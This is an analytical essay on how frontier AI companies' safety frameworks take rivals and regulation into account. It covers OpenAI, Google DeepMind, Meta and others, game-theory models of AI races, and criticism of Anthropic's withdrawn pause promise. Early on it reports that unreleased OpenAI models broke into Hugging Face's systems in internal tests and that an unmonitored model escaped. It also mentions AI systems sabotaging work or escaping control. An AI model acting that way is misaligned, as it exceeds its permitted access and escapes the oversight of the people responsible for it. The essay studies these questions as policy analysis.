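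OpenAI added the exception in a revision that also loosened other parts of the framework, for other reasons. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI rated risks from Low to Critical and could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower. The April 2025 version removed the two lower ratings. It also dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without capability thresholds.

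OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its support for state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. For nuclear weapons, it cited the physical barriers to building them and the difficulty of studying the risk without classified information. Neither explanation depends on what rivals do or on a lack of regulation. OpenAI listed the exception as one of twelve changes, under the heading of clarifying its focus on marginal risk.

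In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Earlier that month, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Unreleased OpenAI models had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal tests. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach because of these two developments and its rapid internal progress. It did not cite competitors' conduct or the absence of regulation.

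Part of the problem was OpenAI's own misjudgement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

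OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 1 September *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI published a further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November, but the April 2025 text is still the latest known edition of the Preparedness Framework.

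The exception therefore still stands, and OpenAI did not say in August whether the new text will keep it. This matters more now that OpenAI has a model at the Critical threshold. The exception covers both thresholds, so if a rival carelessly built an equally dangerous model, OpenAI could have grounds to relax its safeguards during development as well as at release.

### Google DeepMind's routine comparison

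Google DeepMind has less need for an exception because it considers other companies' models in its ordinary release decisions. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can publicly release a model that reaches a misuse threshold only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. To decide this, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to deploy the model, and how often related harms have happened. It also considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from its own release is "likely low".

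Google DeepMind's rule rests on the same argument as OpenAI's but has fewer conditions. It does not require the company to announce that a rival's weak safeguards influenced its decision, or to stay more protective than that rival. However, the rival's safeguards are only one consideration among several, so their weakness does not automatically make a risk acceptable.

Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for model weights at each of its most serious thresholds, but it can accept other security measures it judges adequate, for example because they match or exceed the security of other models with similar capabilities. Matching is easier than meeting OpenAI's requirement to be more protective. The wording does not specify whose models count, so the comparison could include Google's own.

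Google DeepMind's security rule for models that can automate AI research takes rivals' models into account, but its list of considerations for deploying them does not. It makes sense to treat the danger from these models differently from misuse, because a rival's carelessness does not reduce the risk that Google's own system will sabotage the company's work or escape its control.

Google DeepMind also argues more broadly that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic used similar reasoning when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Google DeepMind, however, does not connect the point to the law. It wants the whole industry to adopt these safeguards, which could happen through a statute, a private agreement or companies copying one another.

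The framework has had four versions since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, and the latest is stricter in some respects. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, counts a new set of lower thresholds and a higher security standard for misuse as improvements, but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. That weakness matters especially when the company judges its rivals' safeguards, because a company under commercial pressure has an interest in finding them poor.

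### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta once went further than either company by making other developers' models part of its definition of danger. Its Frontier AI Framework set thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, quotes the passage. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 3 February 2025.

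Under a strict reading of "uniquely", a Meta model that only matches the dangerous help already on sale elsewhere never reaches the threshold. A rival's model could therefore keep Meta's from counting as dangerous, and Meta would have no adjustment to announce. OpenAI avoids this result by using a fixed 2021 baseline for biological risk. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which METR also quotes, likewise used a baseline without generative AI. At those two companies, a rival's model can affect which safeguards are sufficient, but it cannot stop the company's own model from counting as dangerous.

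Meta dropped the test in April 2026. Under version 2, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic plan. A model can contribute substantially even if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, so a model that only matches its rivals can now reach the threshold. On this point Meta made its framework less dependent on rivals, less than two months after Anthropic had made its own more dependent on them. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta attributes the new version to its more capable and more personalised models, and calls that version more rigorous.

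Another change in wording is harder to interpret. In the earlier version, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The matching sentence in version 2 mentions only a list of measures that Meta will take. But elsewhere in the document, Meta writes that it would develop or deploy such a model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which still implies that it would wait.

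Meta still compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and other companies. It uses the comparison to anticipate risks, choose tests and see which safeguards might work, and it promises to publish the results in a report when it releases the model. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve deployment. The description of the reference class does not permit Meta to weaken its safeguards on the grounds that another company's are weak.

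### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR compares the twelve frameworks under nine headings, such as capability thresholds, security and conditions for halting development. None of the headings concerns rivals, so its tallies do not show how many frameworks have clauses that depend on them. The definitions of danger that METR quotes from Microsoft, Amazon and xAI mention neither competitors nor regulation.

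Microsoft rates a model by how much help it gives to people with particular levels of skill. For example, a model rates High for biological weapons if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a general scientific education. It rates Low if it refuses to answer or only repeats public information. Amazon's thresholds describe abilities that could cause severe risks to public safety, and Amazon says its developers will apply appropriate safeguards once a model crosses one.

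xAI, now part of SpaceX, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". With wording that loose, a company hardly needs an exception for careless rivals. METR also finds that all three companies set conditions for halting deployment, but that only Microsoft sets conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI therefore had no promise to stop development of the kind that Anthropic removed.

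These quotations are limited evidence, because a company could leave rivals out of its threshold definitions and still consider them when deciding whether to release a model, as Google DeepMind does.

### How the clauses compare

The table sets these provisions beside Anthropic's. A dash means that the passages METR quotes do not cover the point.

| Company | Version and date | Provision | Trigger | Who decides | Is the public told? | Government or competitors? |
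|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Some duties to delay depend on rivals; can argue that its model adds little risk | Rivals' capabilities and safeguards | Two executives; Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Yes, in Risk Reports | Both; must describe its efforts to encourage regulation |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Can lower its safeguards but must stay more protective than the rival | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Chief executive or a designee; Board can reverse | Yes | Competitors only |
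| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Considers other models when it judges whether a risk is acceptable | Similarly capable public models with few safeguards | The company's own governance bodies | The rule requires no announcement | Competitors only |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Compares each model with similar ones; no longer asks if it "uniquely" enables harm | Every frontier model | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes, results appear in its reports | Other models only |
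| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as compared in December 2025 | None in the quoted definitions | — | — | — | Neither |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as compared in December 2025 | None in the quoted definitions | — | — | — | Neither |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as compared in December 2025 | None in the quoted definitions | — | — | — | Neither |

Anthropic is the only company in the table known to have cited the lack of regulation when it loosened its framework, and it gave other reasons too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify their provisions by pointing to what other developers do. Meta gave neither reason when it rewrote its thresholds, nor did OpenAI when it removed persuasion from its framework. The quoted passages from Microsoft, Amazon and xAI contain neither reason.

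Binding regulation would still affect the provisions that mention only rivals. If a law required every developer it covered to keep strong safeguards, OpenAI would rarely have grounds to use its exception, although a developer outside the law's reach could still give it grounds. Laws that require only disclosure, like those in California and New York, could make the exception easier to use. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards before it lowers its own, and the rival's published framework and risk assessments would help it do so.

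## The case that one company's restraint does not help without common rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all let other developers' conduct affect how careful they must be. The reasoning, which Anthropic has explained most fully, is that one company's restraint achieves little, and may even do harm, if its competitors do not hold back too. If that is right, a promise to pause offers little protection until a law or an agreement holds every developer to the same limits.

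### The argument step by step

A man-made pandemic does the same harm whichever company's AI model helped to cause it. The public is exposed to the total risk from all developers' models, so Anthropic argues that a developer should consider how its decisions affect that total, not only the risk from its own models.

If one careful developer stops, its customers, investors and researchers can move to competitors. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing. It added that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up. Lawfare quotes both passages and agrees that a single company's pause would accomplish little, though it says a halt by frontier developers may be the responsible course.

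The company that stops also loses its means of making other developers safer. Its revenue pays for safety research, and much of that research needs up-to-date models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares slowing down in 2023 to fix the problems of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By the same reasoning, a company that fell well behind would learn little about the most advanced models by studying its own.

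A company that stopped competing would also lose influence, because its competitors would have less reason to copy it. In a 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that other companies had followed Anthropic's safety framework within months.

Once the careful company has dropped out, a rival that skips a month of testing gains a month on the others, who must then skip it too or fall behind. A binding rule that makes every developer run the same tests removes this advantage. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, Semafor reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

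This argument predates the policies it is now used to support. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) warned that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. It summarised *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper by three of the company's researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019). The paper describes a race in which coming first is worth more than coming second. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals can expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Every company may end up in much the same position in the race as before, but with more dangerous products.

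Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom in this way. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability, industry self-regulation and market pressure together make those companies bear the consequences of their safety failures. This supports the case for common rules, although only some of these pressures come from binding regulation.

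### When a pause lowers the total risk

The companies' argument depends on a comparison of quantities. A pause lowers the total risk only if

risk removed > risk displaced to other developers + safety benefits lost.

Suppose a careful developer poses 1 point of risk and three rivals pose 2 points each, for a total of 7. (A point could be a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Adding chances this small is nearly exact.) If the careful developer stops and its rivals carry on as before, the total falls to 6. To cancel this reduction, the rivals would have to add a full point between them. Split evenly, that is a third of a point each, or about 17 percent more risk than each already poses.

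This calculation leaves out the lost safety benefits. If the careful developer's published research had been keeping each rival's risk 0.2 points lower, losing that research would raise their combined risk by 0.6 points. The pause would then increase overall risk if the rivals' faster development added more than 0.4 points in all.

A pause removes less risk when the developer is more careful. If the developer posed only 0.3 points of risk, an increase of 0.1 points at each of its three rivals would cancel the benefit. If one of the 2-point rivals paused instead, the other three developers would have to add a total of 2 points to cancel it. The argument against pausing alone is therefore stronger for a careful company than for a careless one.

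However, a company can show restraint while continuing to develop AI. A safeguard that halves the careful developer's risk and drives away few of its customers removes half a point of risk and gives rivals little extra business. The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against safeguards that do little harm to a company's business.

The argument that one company's restraint does not help is stronger for misuse than for the danger that a company's own AI system escapes its control. An attacker can switch to a careless rival's model. But if two companies are each building a system that could escape, each system adds a separate risk of disaster, and stopping work on one removes that risk unless the rival speeds up in response.

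### What happens when every developer reasons this way

Suppose that four developers each pose 1 point of risk. Each is considering dropping some expensive safeguards, which would double its own risk. Each decides that one more point is small compared with the 3 points the others already pose. All four drop the safeguards, and the total risk doubles from 4 points to 8.

All four companies were right about the size of their own contributions. The reasoning becomes more persuasive as more companies act on it, because each one adds the same amount of danger to a larger total. The first company to relax increases the total by a quarter, from 4 to 5, while the last increases it by only a seventh, from 7 to 8.

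This example shows that the argument from marginal risk can confuse two claims. The first is that a company's restraint would cause others to add risk, so the total would hardly fall. This may be true. The second is that the company's own risk is small compared with everyone else's, which does not justify creating it. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe from one company is just as bad whether other companies have created a further 3 percent or none. The company still needs to show that the benefits of its model outweigh the risk it adds.

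Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a rival has already published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and another developer can reasonably treat that risk as unavoidable. But the safeguards a rival will use next year are not fixed, and they may depend on what that developer does. In the example, each developer treated the others' 3 points as unavoidable while the others were making the same decision.

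Anthropic reports absolute risk, which offers some protection against this mistake. If all four developers did the same, the public would at least learn that the total had reached 8.

The example is also a good argument for common rules, because no company can bring the total back to 4 by itself. But if the others don't respond by adding risk, a developer that restores its own safeguards still lowers the total from 8 to 7, though the public needs a larger reduction.

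### How rivals respond in a model of a race

Whether rivals add risk depends on their incentives. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models several teams racing to develop the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

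A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, all with the same safety level s, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount gains 1/μ in its chance of winning for each unit it cuts, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n when the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain, se/μ, equals the cost, 1/n. This gives

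s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ set to 1. The last column is for teams that all know one another's capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster, no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster, every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
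| 4 | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 61% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams and more hostility between them. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also increases the risk, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. These results support the companies' claim that competition can push everyone towards danger, even when every team would prefer to avoid a disaster.

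In the model, restraint by one team can still help. If one of four teams with enmity 1 and no knowledge of capabilities left the race, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 67 percent. A promise of complete safety can have an even larger effect, but this depends on how the rival responds. When two teams have μ and e both equal to 1, each normally chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one team credibly commits to complete safety and its rival stays at 0.5, the rival wins seven times in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only to 44 percent.

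But the rival can now win without taking so many risks. If it chooses safety level s, it wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2), which is highest when s is about 0.82. The rival then wins two-thirds of the time, and the chance of disaster drops to about 12 percent. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but it follows from their assumptions. The displaced risk here is negative, since the rival becomes safer when the pressure on it eases.

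The companies can reply that this example has only one rival, and that with more than one, the rivals would still race one another. The model also assumes that all teams have the same attitude to risk, whereas the companies' argument is about a careful developer giving way to careless ones. These replies are fair, but they make the argument depend on particular facts about the rivals rather than on competition alone.

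### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Even if restraint by one company fails, something short of a binding law might work, depending on what each company would do if it expected the others to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by relaxing its safeguards whatever the others do. In the table, higher numbers are better, and company A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B relaxes |
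|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A relaxes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two companies, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or relax their safety frameworks. If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by relaxing and 3 by restraining itself. If B relaxes, A gets 2 by relaxing and 1 by restraining itself. A therefore does better by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both relax and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained themselves. In a single round, promising restraint would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise, so they need someone to enforce the better outcome.

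An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, differs in one respect. Each company would rather restrain if the other does.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A relaxes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A company does badly if it restrains itself alone, so two competitors may both relax their safety frameworks for fear that the other will. But if each promises restraint on condition that the other does the same, and each trusts the other's promise, neither has a reason to break its own. Such promises can then be enough to keep both restrained.

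How much A must trust B depends on the payoffs. Let p be the chance that B restrains. A expects 1 + 3p from restraining and 2 + p from relaxing, so by the rule that Askell and colleagues give, it should restrain if p is more than one half. If the payoff for restraining alone rose from 1 to 1.5, perhaps because customers rewarded the safer company, that threshold would fall to one third. In both games, a fine of more than 1 for relaxing would make restraint the better choice whatever the other company did.

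The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to trust them all. If a developer needs all three of its rivals to show restraint, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all three will is only 51 percent. This is a reason to want a law even when most companies mean well.

In reality, companies make these decisions many times. Askell and colleagues point out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game, because a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate tomorrow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse a race of this kind between two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The outcome depends on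 the size of that risk:

- When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and the two firms cannot sustain pacing (slowing down so that safety work can keep up).
- When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but constant racing is not. A leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows.

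The intermediate case, which resembles an assurance game, partly supports the companies' claim. Both firms would do better if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. In a numerical example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The high-risk case counts against the claim, because a company that thought disaster likely enough would have a selfish reason to slow down alone.

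In the low-risk case, unlike both games in the tables, the two firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they have no wish to cooperate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. In a single round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The safe pair therefore does better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. The public might consider a far smaller chance intolerable, and would then need a law to protect it from a choice that suits both companies.

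### Which game the companies describe

The Anthropic executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" fits both games, because in both a company loses if it alone holds back. The games differ in what a company would do if its rivals held back too. Anthropic's stated preferences are those of a company in an assurance game. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if other frontier developers did the same under verifiable conditions. In its policy, the company likewise promises to match competitors if all of them have strong safety measures.

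Amodei's plan for pacing fits the same description. The first step, which Anthropic commits to taking whatever others do, is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon voiced support for pacing.

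Companies' statements that they would show restraint if others did are weak evidence of what they would do. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company has a reason to say this even if it plans to relax its own safeguards, because it gains most when others believe it and keep theirs.

The companies also describe something closer to a prisoner's dilemma when they talk about other developers. Anthropic wants a way to verify any slowdown so that a bad actor could not use it "to jump ahead in secret" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such an actor prefers to race while others hold back. Overall, the companies describe an assurance game among themselves that one untrustworthy developer could spoil. If they are right, the willing companies need proof of one another's conduct, and only the unwilling one needs the threat of a penalty.

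Researchers also disagree about which type of game describes AI competition. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, consider the race between states a "trust dilemma", because racing raises the danger of war and loss of control for both sides. The game may also differ by commitment. A company may willingly test for biological risks if its rivals do, but still be tempted to cheat on an agreement to train smaller models.

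Companies in an assurance game may need the government's help to coordinate, even if it sets no binding limit on AI. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will require government support. Disclosure rules could also help. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, more information raises the danger, because teams run a single race and cannot respond to one another's moves. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see, which is closer to the situation of AI companies, since they release new models repeatedly. Laws that require only transparency may therefore help a company that wants to hold back, even though they set no limits.

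### The assumptions behind the case

The case assumes that rivals would respond to a pause by adding risk. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It argues that a leading company's decision to stop would have a huge impact on the rest of the world, and that it is far from obvious that worse actors would simply move ahead. The companies' best reply is that a pause works as an alarm only if someone with authority acts on it. If governments did nothing, the company would have given up its position and gained only a few weeks of attention.

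The argument also requires that the company really is more careful than its rivals, and every developer has an interest in believing this about itself. If the supposedly careful developer in the first example posed 2 points of risk like the others, its pause would remove twice as much risk, and each rival would have to add two-thirds of a point to cancel the benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. A defender of the argument can reply that developers do differ, and Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on how each developer trains, tests and guards its models. That is plausible, but outside evaluators are needed to establish which company is the careful one.

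Another assumption is that useful safety research requires developing frontier models. Amodei's own essay gives a reason to doubt this, since it describes current models as an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A company that stopped training stronger models could still study the ones it has, though it would need money to do so, and its findings might not apply to the more capable systems its rivals built. These objections are stronger for a pause of several years than for one of several months.

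The argument also holds only if losing a lead does a company serious harm and is hard to reverse. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market late can do better than the first, because they learn from the leader's research and know more about customers and regulation. Amodei says, for example, that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had real commercial consequences. Anthropic still became a leader. The companies can answer that AI now helps to build its successors, so a six-month lead may grow in a way it did not in 2022. Askell and colleagues likewise expect gaps between companies to widen if progress becomes extremely rapid.

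Finally, common rules must cover the developers that matter. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to a pause is getting rival states to commit to it, rather than working out how to verify it. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete for them by regulating less. But a law can help without covering every developer. If a law halved the risk from the careful developer and two of its three rivals in the first example, the total would fall from 7 points to 4.5. The rival outside the law would have to more than double its own risk, from 2 points to 4.5, to cancel the improvement.

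## The case that the reason is an excuse, and the case that binding rules are not needed

Anthropic argues that holding back alone achieves little, and that governments have not made its rivals hold back too. Some critics reply that both problems were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause, and that a promise is only worth having if the company keeps it under such conditions. Another group, including the Trump administration, thinks governments are right not to impose firm limits yet. If so, the lack of a law is not a defect, and companies cannot use it to excuse weaker promises.

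### Whether Anthropic should have seen this coming

The critics' best evidence is Anthropic's 2023 policy. In it, Anthropic refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, so it had clearly thought about competition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, told an Anthropic employee that the whole point of commitments is that others can rely on them in an unfavourable environment, "not just when they're easy to make". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange and agrees that Anthropic broke important promises.

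Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and his account partly supports the critics. He was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, but he had worked with METR on proposals for such policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls believing at the time that nobody could protect model weights from state hackers if very powerful AI arrived soon. He still thought it was good to agree on the goal, start work, and "figure something out" if AI came quickly and no regulation could enforce the plan. So at least one of the designers of these policies foresaw the situation of 2026 and left the response open. He writes that he did not expect people to come to see the policies as hard unilateral commitments.

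Anthropic's own staff encouraged people to see the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company "to a mast". When one critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were, and never claimed they would not change. His colleague Drake Thomas concedes that the first version's text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more ironclad than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

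Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, gives the company's plainest defence: "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point." This is believable, because companies from several continents were still signing joint commitments in Seoul in May 2024. But a wrong forecast excuses a company only if its promise depended on that forecast. The 2023 promise had no exception for slow governments or ordinary competition, though the 2024 footnote added one for careless rivals.

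### Who relied on the promise

Ó hÉigeartaigh accuses Anthropic and its staff of using the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to tougher regulation. He thinks it plausible that the promise also helped to attract investors, though he could not confirm this.

Thomas's answers, which Mowshowitz also quotes, best support the charge about recruitment. Thomas agrees that the policy played some role, but thinks it mattered less than the impression that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says employees gave him that reassurance in 2022 and, after the company had abandoned it, pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Thomas also expects that some staff used the policy to dismiss critics. He declined to discuss fundraising.

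He disputes the charge about legislators. He thinks the promises were meant to make binding rules more likely by showing that if-then commitments worked at real companies. He says they failed because political will changed, few other companies adopted them in substance, and nobody could sensibly set precise thresholds years in advance. Neither he nor Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a customer who chose Anthropic because of the pause.

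### What a withdrawn promise is worth

A promise to pause reassures outsiders only if the company expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. No court could enforce Anthropic's promise, so the penalty for breaking it was anger and lost trust. Karnofsky has presented the angry reaction as another reason to avoid hard commitments. Mowshowitz objects that only the prospect of this anger gave the commitments any force.

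Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for two decades, draws a harsher conclusion. As far as he can recall, whenever AI companies promise to do something safe and expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allows one exception, in which Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google on the promise of an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then broke that promise. His rule is too strong, because Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 as promised, although it first narrowed what they had to withstand. The record better fits a weaker rule, that Anthropic kept its promise when the safeguards were manageable and dropped it when they might have required the company to stop.

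Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, mocked Anthropic for asking people to trust its safety promises in 2024 and shrugging them off in 2026. According to his institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Tegmark said of those bans in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These reversals support the view that companies' promises are fragile in general. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a missing safety law, since a company might change its mind about military work for commercial or patriotic reasons.

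Broken promises also make it harder for companies to restrain one another. In an assurance game, each developer holds back only if it trusts the others to do the same, and developers have less reason to trust each other after seeing Anthropic drop its central promise. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made coordination harder, both between companies and with governments, and that people should now read its "commitments" as statements of intent.

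Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he worries that danger could rise slowly, with nothing forcing anyone to react, if there is no threshold that halts work when a model crosses it. Crossing such a threshold creates a single moment of alarm.

Anthropic's defenders can point to sacrifices the company has made without any promise to pause. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine criticisms of the company, one of which was version 3 of the policy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. They included strict biological safeguards that rivals use as a selling point against Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make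 several of them. Amodei defended the change to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

Such a list is evidence about the company's character, but it cannot replace a commitment, because outsiders learn of each decision only after Anthropic has made it. Mowshowitz promised when he first criticised version 3 that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent, so the delay may not meet his standard.

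### Open revision and impossible promises

Many of the critics accept part of Anthropic's defence. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, and considers an open break more honest than a silent one later. He adds that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right, although he also wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause. These critics still object that breaking a promise harms the people who believed it, even when there is a good reason to break it.

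People also disagree about how open Anthropic was about the revision. Thomas says that many staff could read early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still contained the promise. The discussion doesn't show that Anthropic had already decided to make the change, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. But for more than a year, people inside the company had a better idea than the public of how firm the promise was.

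Anthropic could instead have kept the promise until a careless rival forced it to reconsider, and then used its 2024 exception. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, the old policy's safeguards and a new list of achievable goals. He also doubted that using the exception would alarm anyone, and thought other developers might just learn that a company can drop inconvenient commitments without consequences. Critics think other developers learned this anyway from what Anthropic did instead.

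Karnofsky also argues that a promise protects nobody if it can't be kept. He writes that the safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities were "not close to achievable". He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed the thresholds that required those safeguards, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He compares the new goals to a runner aiming for a personal best in a five-kilometre race, who will run faster than if they aimed for a world record.

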